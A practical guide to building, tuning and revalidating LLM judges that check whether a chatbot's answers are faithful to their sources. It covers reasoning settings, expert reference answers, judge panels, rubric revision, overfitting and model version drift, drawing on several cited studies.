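Chain-of-thought prompting means asking a model to reason before it answers. In the SQL audit, it made GPT-4o-mini miss far more unfaithful queries but didn't harm the stronger judges. Kappa rose from 0.72 to 0.79 for Qwen and from 0.71 to 0.79 for Opus, again with overlapping confidence intervals. The difference between models suggests that a team should test chain-of-thought prompting on the model it will use.

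Many current models reason by default, so the choice is often how much reasoning to pay for. Rao and Callison-Burch set their three judges to high effort and compared the results with the default settings. No judge's overall accuracy changed by more than half a percentage point. High effort cost 25% more than medium effort for OpenAI's model, 33% more for DeepSeek's and 108% more for Google's. They didn't test the models with reasoning switched off, so the results don't show whether reasoning itself improves accuracy.

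The content of a judge's reasoning may matter more than its length. Xu and colleagues had judges decide whether each answer in a pair was faithful before comparing the two, but this made little difference. They also tried a prompt that has the judge write a rubric for the particular question before applying it. This raised GPT-4o's average score from 46% to 51%, and more than half of the gain came from conciseness in question answering. The same prompt lowered GPT-4o-mini's score from 39% to 37%, perhaps because the smaller model wrote poorer rubrics.

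An office whose experts have written a rubric has less need for the judge to generate one. The claim-by-claim prompt given earlier already has the judge give the relevant passages and a short reason before each label, which is a sensible amount of reasoning to start with.

### Giving the judge an expert's answer

A judge may also grade badly because it can't answer the question itself. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested this in *No Free Labels* with 200 questions, 160 on business and finance and the rest on mathematics and reasoning. Six models answered each question, and three analysts with finance degrees marked each of the 1,200 answers as correct, incorrect or uncertain. The researchers removed the 13% of cases without a clear majority for correct or incorrect.

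Five of the models then judged the answers with no reference answer, with a reference answer the judge had written itself, or with one that a human expert had written or corrected. The table gives their kappas with the analysts' labels. The last two columns cover only the questions the judge had got wrong when it answered them itself.

| Judge | No reference | Own answer | Expert's answer | Questions it got wrong, no reference | Questions it got wrong, expert's answer |
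|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Phi-4 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| Yi 1.5, 34B | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.55 |

The expert's answer helped every judge, most of all on questions the judge couldn't answer itself. The small Qwen model, when given the expert's answer, agreed with the analysts more than GPT-4o did when given its own answer (0.63 against 0.52). Qwen lost this advantage when the judges had to choose between two answers, scoring 0.56 to GPT-4o's 0.64. The analysts had used the experts' answers when labelling, which probably favours judges given the same answers.

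Giving the judge a wrong reference answer is worse than giving it none. On the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, kappa was 0.69 when the prompt included the expert's answer, 0.46 when it included no reference and 0.21 when it included a deliberately wrong version of the expert's answer. The mathematics and reasoning questions came from MT-Bench, a widely used benchmark, and 15 of the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for them were already wrong or inconsistent.

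However, references don't have to be written by hand. When people had confirmed that GPT-4o's answers were correct, using them as references gave a kappa of 0.61, not significantly below the 0.69 for the experts' answers. Creating each business question took about an hour, so checking a model's draft could save experts a lot of time.

A faithfulness judge already has the source, which provides much of the information a reference answer would, so the office should expect a smaller gain from adding one. An expert's answer is most useful where the source is hard to apply. Suppose a user says she moved on 3 March and asks for the last day she can report it. The source gives only "within 28 days". If an expert has written that the answer is 31 March, the expert has already settled whether the day of the move counts, and even a weak judge can check the date.

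The prompt must tell the judge to treat the expert's answer as one of several correct answers and to check faithfulness against the source. Otherwise, the judge may reject details that the source supports but the expert left out, as OpenAI's scoring does. It may also compare the wording of the two answers and once again reject accurate paraphrases. Experts can prepare answers only for questions the office expects, so for new questions from the public, the judge will have to rely on the source alone.

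### Several judges

Judges often make related errors, which limits how much a panel can improve on its members. If three judges were each wrong on 10% of answers and their errors were unrelated, a majority vote would be wrong on only 2.8%. Rao and Callison-Burch checked how their three LLM judges had decided the 84 cases where Jev was most confident but wrong. The LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were unrelated. Human raters had disagreed about many of these cases, so some of the errors are debatable. But a panel that took the middle verdict of the three LLM judges didn't beat the most accurate individual judge on any of the nine datasets.

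The three-judge panels that Xu and colleagues tested failed for a different reason. Their members hardly agreed, with a Krippendorff's alpha of little more than 0.2 even on the best part of the benchmark. Voting can't correct for judges that are often wrong in unpredictable ways.

Running one judge several times doesn't solve the problem either. Xu and colleagues sampled ten verdicts from each judge and took the majority, which had little effect. In Sunkavalli's study, nine of the 12 judges gave reasonably repeatable marks with one call, and the other three needed two. Averaging more calls made the marks steadier but didn't bring them closer to the human ones.

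The SQL audit seems to contradict these results, because Liu and colleagues report a kappa of 0.79 for a panel of three judges. The next table shows how this result depends on the rule for combining verdicts. The "three stronger judges" are GPT-5.4-mini, Qwen and Opus.

| Rule | Kappa | Share of queries decided |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini alone | 0.63 | 100% |
| Flag if GPT-5.4-mini or GPT-4o-mini flags | 0.07 | 100% |
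| Flag only if both of them flag | 0.57 | 100% |
| Qwen alone | 0.72 | 100% |
| Majority of the three stronger judges | 0.73 | 100% |
| Three stronger judges, only if unanimous | 0.79 | 89.7% |
| Same three and GPT-4o-mini, only if unanimous | 0.83 | 29.0% |

Adding the weak judge to a better one made the results worse under both rules. The majority of the three stronger judges was hardly better than Qwen alone. Only the unanimity rule did clearly better, because it left the 10.3% of queries on which the judges disagreed to a human reviewer. Liu and colleagues attribute this improvement to abstention and say the figure isn't comparable with those for judges that decide every case.

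For example, suppose three judges grade 200 answers and agree on 180. Their majority vote is wrong on 20 answers, 12 where all three agree and 8 where they split, so its accuracy is 90%. If the office counts only the unanimous verdicts, accuracy rises to 93% (168 of 180), although no judge has changed a verdict. If experts then decide the other 20 answers correctly, the whole system reaches 94%, because the experts have corrected the 8 errors among them. The 12 unanimous errors remain, since the experts review only the answers where the judges split.

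In ContextualJudgeBench, Xu and colleagues counted a panel's answer as wrong if the vote produced no clear winner. Liu and colleagues left such cases out, so the two results don't conflict. Neither study shows that a panel that has to decide every case is much better than its best member.

Unanimity can still be a good way to choose which answers a person should read. In the audit, running the three judges cost about $31 per 1,000 queries, nearly all of it for Opus, and left about 103 queries for people to review. An expert in the office who needed five minutes for each would take almost nine hours. The office should also compare the panel with a simpler use of the same hours, such as having experts read every answer its best single judge flags and a sample of those that judge passes.

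### An order in which to try the options

The office should first try the changes that are easy to make and informative. It should change one thing at a time and compare each version's false flags and misses on the tuning part of the golden set.

1. **Check the input.** Read 20 or 30 false flags with the judge's reasons. Supply any missing part of the source or question, and remove details that lead the judge to invent rules. This costs an hour or two and may make other changes unnecessary.
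2. **Separate the prompts.** Grade faithfulness, completeness and conciseness in different calls. The main benefit will probably be in conciseness.
3. **Try other models.** Run two or three recent ones with the same prompt. If the present judge is a small or old model, this is likely to help more than further work on the wording.
4. **Adjust the reasoning.** Ask for a short reason before the verdict if the prompt doesn't already do so. Pay for higher effort only if it reduces errors on the office's own answers.
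5. **Add expert answers for difficult questions.** Begin with common questions that require a calculation or combine several rules, and have an expert check a model's draft. Update these answers whenever the source changes.
6. **Add more judges last.** Use them if each is good by itself, they make different errors, and experts have time for the answers on which they disagree.

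## Revising the judge from its disagreements with experts, and keeping it valid

Once the office has chosen a model and supplied the right input, most of the errors the office can still fix come from the rubric. The answers on which the judge and the experts disagree show what to change.

### The revision loop

1. Run the judge on the tuning part of the golden set and list every disagreement, keeping false flags and misses apart.
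2. For each one, read the source, the answer and both sides' reasons, and decide whether the judge, the rubric or the expert was wrong.
3. Group the disagreements by cause and change one thing to deal with the largest group.
4. Run the new version on the whole tuning part. Note which verdicts it corrected and which correct verdicts it spoiled.
5. Repeat until the remaining errors have no common cause, then run the final version once on the test part.

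If someone has read the 24 false flags from the 200-answer test, those answers belong in the tuning part, and the office needs newly labelled answers for the final test.

| Finding | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The judge broke a clear rule | The rubric allows unit conversions, but the judge rejected "four weeks" | Add an example or try another model |
| The rubric has no rule for the case | Nobody has decided whether "fined" may replace "penalty" | Have the experts agree on a rule and relabel every answer it affects |
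| The expert was wrong | An expert passed "will lead to a penalty" | Correct the label and leave the judge alone |

Step 2 depends on the experts' written reasons. Google's Chrome for Developers guide, *Build an expert judge*, recommends using these reasons to resolve mismatches with the judge. If a second expert disagrees with the first, the guide advises the team to stop and fix the rubric before anyone labels more answers. Forum AI settles the standards before tuning, which avoids much of the relabelling that rubric changes require.

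A wrong label can do more damage than a wrong verdict. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a program that imported human reviews of contracts and recorded a clause as compliant unless it found a particular piece of text. It therefore labeled one agreement compliant even though the required tax clauses were missing. An automatic process then deleted the tax rules from the contract-checking model's prompt because this raised the model's agreement with the labels. A judge's rubric could lose correct rules in the same way.

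Reviewing only the disagreements creates a bias, because every label an expert corrects moves towards the judge's verdict. The experts should also re-examine a sample of answers on which they and the judge agreed.

An office short of expert time might prefer to revise the rubric wherever several judges disagree with each other. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this by having a language model rewrite the parts of the rubric that five judges disagreed on most. On news summaries, Krippendorff's alpha among the judges rose by 0.069, but their agreement with experts did not detectably change. On medical conversations and chatbot dialogues, neither kind of agreement clearly improved. Because a revision can make judges more consistent without making them more accurate, the office still needs expert labels to check whether accuracy improved.

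### A revision that passes answer A and still fails answer B

Suppose the judge rejects answer A ("You have four weeks to tell us you have moved; if you are late you could be fined as much as £50") on the grounds that the source mentions neither weeks nor a fine. Wahi reports a similar error in a real LLM judge of contract reviews, which failed a correct explanation for lacking a set phrase.

The experts passed answer A and have agreed that "fined" and "penalty" mean the same to the office's readers. The rubric currently has this rule:

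```
SUPPORTED: according to the source, the claim is true. Different
wording is fine if the meaning is the same.
```

The rule is correct, but it doesn't explain how to tell whether the meaning is the same. A tempting edit is to make it more generous:

```
SUPPORTED: the claim keeps the main point of the source. Ignore
differences of wording.
```

The judge now passes answer A, but it also passes answer B ("Late reports will lead to a penalty of £50"). A better revision makes the judge identify a difference of fact before it rejects anything:

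```
SUPPORTED: the claim is true according to the source, whatever words
it uses. To reject a claim, name the fact that differs or that the
source lacks, such as a quantity, a limit, a condition, how certain
something is, or who must act. A different word for the same fact,
such as "fine" for "penalty", is not a reason to reject.
```

Examples from another page, which reads: "Apply within 14 days. Late
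applications may be refused."
- "You have two weeks to apply." SUPPORTED: the quantity is equal.
- "If you apply late, we could turn you down." SUPPORTED: "could" is
  as uncertain as "may".
- "Late applications will be refused." NOT_FOUND: the source leaves
  open whether this will happen.
```

Under this rule, the judge can't reject "four weeks", because 28 days is the same quantity. It can still reject answer B, which changes both the certainty and the limit. The rubric's examples come from another page so that answers A and B remain a fair test. If the rubric included "four weeks", a judge that passed answer A might only be copying the example.

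The office then runs all three versions on its tuning part, which in this invented case has 100 faithful and 50 unfaithful answers.

| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | False flags | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Fails | Fails | 15 of 100 | 10 of 50 |
| "Keeps the main point" | Passes | Passes | 4 of 100 | 21 of 50 |
| "Name the fact that differs" | Passes | Fails | 7 of 100 | 11 of 50 |

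The generous rule has the fewest false flags but more than doubles the misses, much like the prompt changes in the SQL audit. The last rule corrects nine false flags and adds one. Two equally good rules would produce a split at least that uneven only about 2% of the time, so the improvement is probably real. The one extra miss could easily be chance. Before adopting the rule, the office should also run the paired paraphrase test, which contains many more cases like A and B.

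Revising the rubric doesn't always help. Wahi revised the rubric of a judge that scored the quality of 54 software directories four times, tightening definitions and adding rules for known faults. The judge matched the reference scores exactly on 46% of the directories at the start and on 43% to 46% after each revision. When Wahi had the judge give its reason before the score instead of after it, the figure rose to 52%. Wahi concludes that constraining the output order works better than rewording the rubric, but 52% is only three directories more than at the start. If two or three revisions aimed at the same error achieve nothing, the office should try a different model or a different kind of change.

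### Labelled examples from the same source

Putting expert-labelled examples in a judge's prompt is a common way to convey what the experts want. Willison (2024) passes on advice from the consultant Hamel Husain that experts should write critiques detailed enough for a new employee to understand, so that the critiques can serve as examples for the judge. Han and Kim cite earlier research in which representative examples tended to raise agreement with human raters and more complex rubrics tended to lower it.

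Examples about the same source can help much more. FaithJudge, described in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, receives nine other summaries of the same article along with the one it grades. In those nine, human annotators had marked the faulty words, the type of fault and the relevant part of the article. The table compares each model's balanced accuracy on FaithBench with these examples to its best result from three ordinary prompts.

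| Model | Best ordinary prompt | With annotated summaries |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 68.8% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 79.5% |
| Llama-3.3, 70B | 66.6% | 77.5% |
| Qwen-2.5, 72B | 64.3% | 73.2% |
| Qwen-2.5, 7B | 57.9% | 71.9% |
| Llama-3.1, 8B | 60.9% | 60.8% |

Five of the six models improved by 9 to 15 points, while the small Llama model did not improve. These figures exclude the doubtful cases. When the researchers counted those as unfaithful, o3-mini scored 77.6% with the annotations and 65.2% without. With more examples, the judge caught more unfaithful summaries but also wrongly flagged slightly more faithful ones.

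The method needs labels for the same source because much of the information in the annotations is specific to that source. Language models often make similar mistakes with the same passage. If an article says only that people believed the Earth was flat, and annotators have marked "the Earth was flat" as an error in one summary, the judge can recognise that error in another summary without having to find it unaided. The annotation is of little use for an article on an unrelated subject.

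An office has an advantage over a news site here, because many of its users ask about the same few pages. If 20 pages attract most of the questions, ten labelled answers per page would take 200 labels. These examples should include accurate paraphrases as well as errors, or the judge may learn only what to reject. When a page changes, the office has to check or remove the examples for that page. It should also report results separately for pages with and without examples.

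### Making a judge flag only clear faults

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes the most drastic published attempt to reduce false flags. MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for teachers and pupils, had 21 judges, each looking for one kind of fault, such as false facts, excessive praise or unsupported claims. Its analysts could not keep up with the flags, most of which revealed no real problem. When a second judge re-examined 140,000 flags from six months, it failed to confirm 94% of them.

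The team made three kinds of change, in different combinations for different judges:

- **Softer rubrics.** Some judges now had to pass anything debatable, or flag a fault only if it dominated the response. Others had to consider the response as a whole, whereas before any one item on a checklist could trigger a flag.
- **Repeated runs.** Most judges ran up to three, four or five times on the same response and flagged it only if every run failed it. The process stopped at the first pass, which kept the cost low.
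- **A suitable model for each judge.** The team chose among three models according to the task.

The revision made the rubric for excessive praise much more lenient. One of the original rules flagged any response with three or more phrases of praise close together, including responses in which teachers' assistants praised a pupil's work and then corrected it. The new rule flags a response only if it has at least five phrases of praise, the praise visibly displaces the teaching, and the fault is obvious on a careful first reading.

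As a check, the team wrote 570 responses with blatant faults, which the judges still had to catch. The team also ran the judges on 2,482 ordinary responses to difficult made-up requests.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags on the ordinary responses | 4,002 | 88 |
| Correct flags | 24 | 43 |
| Share of flags that were correct | 0.6% | 48.9% |
| Blatant faults caught, lowest result for any judge | 73.3% | 100% |

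This is a large improvement for the analysts, but the team did not validate the judges against independent expert labels. It checked the earlier flags partly with fixed rules and the later ones entirely by hand, so the two percentages aren't strictly comparable. It also used the same 2,482 responses to choose the settings and to report the results.

The larger gap concerns mild faults. The judge of unsupported claims is the closest of the 21 to a faithfulness judge, and it went from flagging about 4% of the ordinary responses to none. It caught every blatant case before and after the change, so those cases can't show whether it now passes answers like B, which differs from its source by only a few words.

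An office should therefore adopt only parts of this method. Requiring a fault to dominate the answer is sensible for conciseness, because one spare phrase does no harm. It would be a mistake for faithfulness, because a single unsupported claim fails the answer under the strict rule.

Requiring every run to flag an answer also means missing more unfaithful answers. Suppose a judge flags an accurate paraphrase in 30% of runs and an unfaithful answer in 80%. If the runs are independent, three runs will all flag the paraphrase only 3% of the time, but they will all flag the unfaithful answer only 51% of the time. In practice, runs of the same model tend to repeat the same errors, and repetition can't remove a false flag that the judge raises every time. Yang and colleagues measured correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between the errors of repeated runs of their Qwen judges on one dataset. At MagicSchool,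 going from one run to three reduced the flags of three judges by about 40%, but the team thinks most of the improvement came from the rubric changes.

The voting rule should depend on which error is more common. The judges in AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* were too lenient, and a rule that needed only four "invalid" votes out of 14 to reject an answer worked better.

### Overfitting and noise

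Each revision fits the judge more closely to the tuning part, including its chance quirks, which is overfitting. A rubric may end up with a rule for one odd answer, or the office may keep a version that scored best by luck. Suppose the office tests 50 prompts on 200 answers, and every prompt has a true accuracy of 84%. If their errors were unrelated, the best prompt would score about 90% by luck. Prompts for the same model share many errors, so the actual overestimate will be smaller.

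Wahi's code judge agreed with the labels on 80% of the 15 directories used for tuning, but on only 51.9% of all 54. That implies about 41% agreement on the other 39. Overfitting may not explain the whole drop, because senior engineers scored the 15 directories, while a model tuned to their scores labelled the rest.

Verdicts also vary between runs. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) used a judge to rate short moral reflections that a model had written about web documents. Over about 50 revisions of the judge's prompt, its kappa with human reviewers rose from 0.37 to 0.55. But kappa could differ by about 0.13 between two runs of the same prompt, most of the total gain, so a single revision that appears to add 0.05 may have had no effect.

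The team therefore tested one change at a time and did not act on small changes in kappa. They read the judge's reasons and rejected edits that gave the right score for the wrong reason, then froze the judge before using it. The reviewers were still adding and discussing labels during the tuning, so the team calls its figures illustrative. The task was also very different from checking faithfulness, but an office could adopt the same habits. It could also run each serious candidate three times and compare the averages.

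If the office compares many versions, it needs a third set of labelled answers for choosing between them, so that the test set stays unused. TruLens' *From Judge Scores to Evidence*, a tutorial for a free evaluation tool, demonstrates this with 72 news summaries that experts had rated for relevance. It used 24 to find the judge's errors, 24 to compare revised rubrics and 24 for the final test. On the second set, one revision made several measures of agreement worse, and the author dropped it.

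In the final test, the new rubric reduced the average error from 0.127 to 0.103 on a scale from 0 to 1. But at the pass mark, the judge passed four poor summaries instead of two, and kappa fell from 0.83 to 0.66. Two summaries caused the whole fall, so the test is too small to show which rubric is better. These mixed results show why the office should choose its main measure before the test. If the office uses the judge to decide which answers to release, that measure should be the judge's false flags and misses at the pass mark.

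### When the judge's model changes

A validated judge can become invalid when its underlying model changes. At MagicSchool, a vendor's upgrade to the model behind the factual-accuracy judge cut the pass rate from 97% to 11% in a day. The responses had not become worse, but the team had to spend time establishing that.

The office could find the cause much faster by keeping a fixed reference set of 50 to 100 labelled answers, including accurate paraphrases and near-copies with one wrong fact, along with the judge's verdicts on them. If the pass rate drops, the office runs the judge on the same answers again. A large change in the verdicts means the judge has changed. If the verdicts stay the same, the chatbot or the questions have probably changed.

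Newer models aren't reliably stricter or more lenient. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of several models score the same research proposals. The new version of Qwen was more lenient, while GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 and changed the pass/fail result for 33% of a set of 220 proposals. A small update to a Mistral model had a worse effect, as the new version gave 93% of the proposals one identical score, although it still wrote a specific comment on each.

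Zhang and Yang propose a check of about 200 calls on labelled reference items before a team adopts a new version:

1. If the new version no longer separates good items from bad ones, don't use it.
2. If it ranks the items differently, by more than the old version's rankings vary between runs, score the old material again or keep the old version.
3. If it is only stricter or more lenient throughout, adjust the scores or the pass mark.

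Their thresholds are provisional, and they tested the check on research proposals, not faithfulness. A pass/fail judge also has no scores to adjust, so if it becomes stricter, the office has to revise the rubric or keep the old model. The order of the questions is still useful, because adjusting the pass mark can't repair a judge that no longer distinguishes good answers from bad.

The office should request a dated version of the model instead of whatever is newest, and record it with the prompt, settings and parser. Zhang and Yang warn that a dated version on a provider's servers may still change. Only a model that the office stores and runs itself is fixed, so with a hosted model the office should rerun the reference set regularly, even if nothing seems to have changed.

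### When the answers change

A judge can also lose agreement with experts while its model and prompt stay the same. In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) compared automatically revised judge prompts with the original prompt on a stream of 500 turns from online-shopping conversations, changing the mix of good and bad turns partway through. All 12 combinations of judge and revision method lost some of their advantage over the original prompt right after the change. In one of the worst cases, the revised prompt's error went from 58% lower than the original's to 12% higher, then to 25% lower after further revisions. The revised prompt may have done worse on new cases because it fit earlier ones more closely, though the researchers did not establish the cause.

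In most of the tests, revising the judge soon after its errors increased worked better than revising it on a fixed schedule. But each judge received a human score immediately after every turn, which would be too expensive in practice. With fewer labels, false alarms are a problem. If a judge normally agrees with the experts on 90% of answers, a sample of 20 will contain four or more disagreements about 13% of the time by chance. Such a result is a reason to label more answers before deciding whether to edit the rubric.

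| Change | What might go wrong | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's model, prompt, settings or parser | Its standards may shift | Run the old and new versions on the reference set |
| The chatbot's model or prompt | It may paraphrase more, or make new kinds of error | Have experts label a fresh sample of its answers |
| The subject matter or the sources | The rubric's rules and examples may not fit | Label answers about the new material |
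| None that the office knows of | The provider may have altered the model, or users may ask different questions | Rerun the reference set and label a small random sample each month |

### Sending uncertain cases to experts

The office should send experts the answers on which two good judges disagree, and also those on which its own judge changes its verdict between runs. MagicSchool recorded these split verdicts but kept them out of its main queue. That suited a team looking for patterns in its products, but an office that uses its judge to decide which answers to release should have someone read those answers first.

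Judges can also share errors, which a review of their disagreements won't find. In *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed language models, DeepSeek and Claude graded 3,000 responses and disagreed on 252. One of the researchers labelled all of those and another 252 on which the judges had agreed, without seeing their verdicts. With the two groups weighted by their frequency, DeepSeek matched the researcher on 91.4% of responses and Claude on 90.0%. DeepSeek tended to reject good answers and Claude to accept bad ones. The published figures imply that the researcher disagreed with about 6% of the verdicts the judges shared.

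If an expert needs 12 minutes per answer, an office with ten expert hours a month can have 50 answers read. It might choose 30 answers with split verdicts and 20 at random from the rest. The new labels can go into the tuning part for the next revision. If the office uses the split verdicts to estimate the judge's error rates, it has to weight them, as with any enriched sample.
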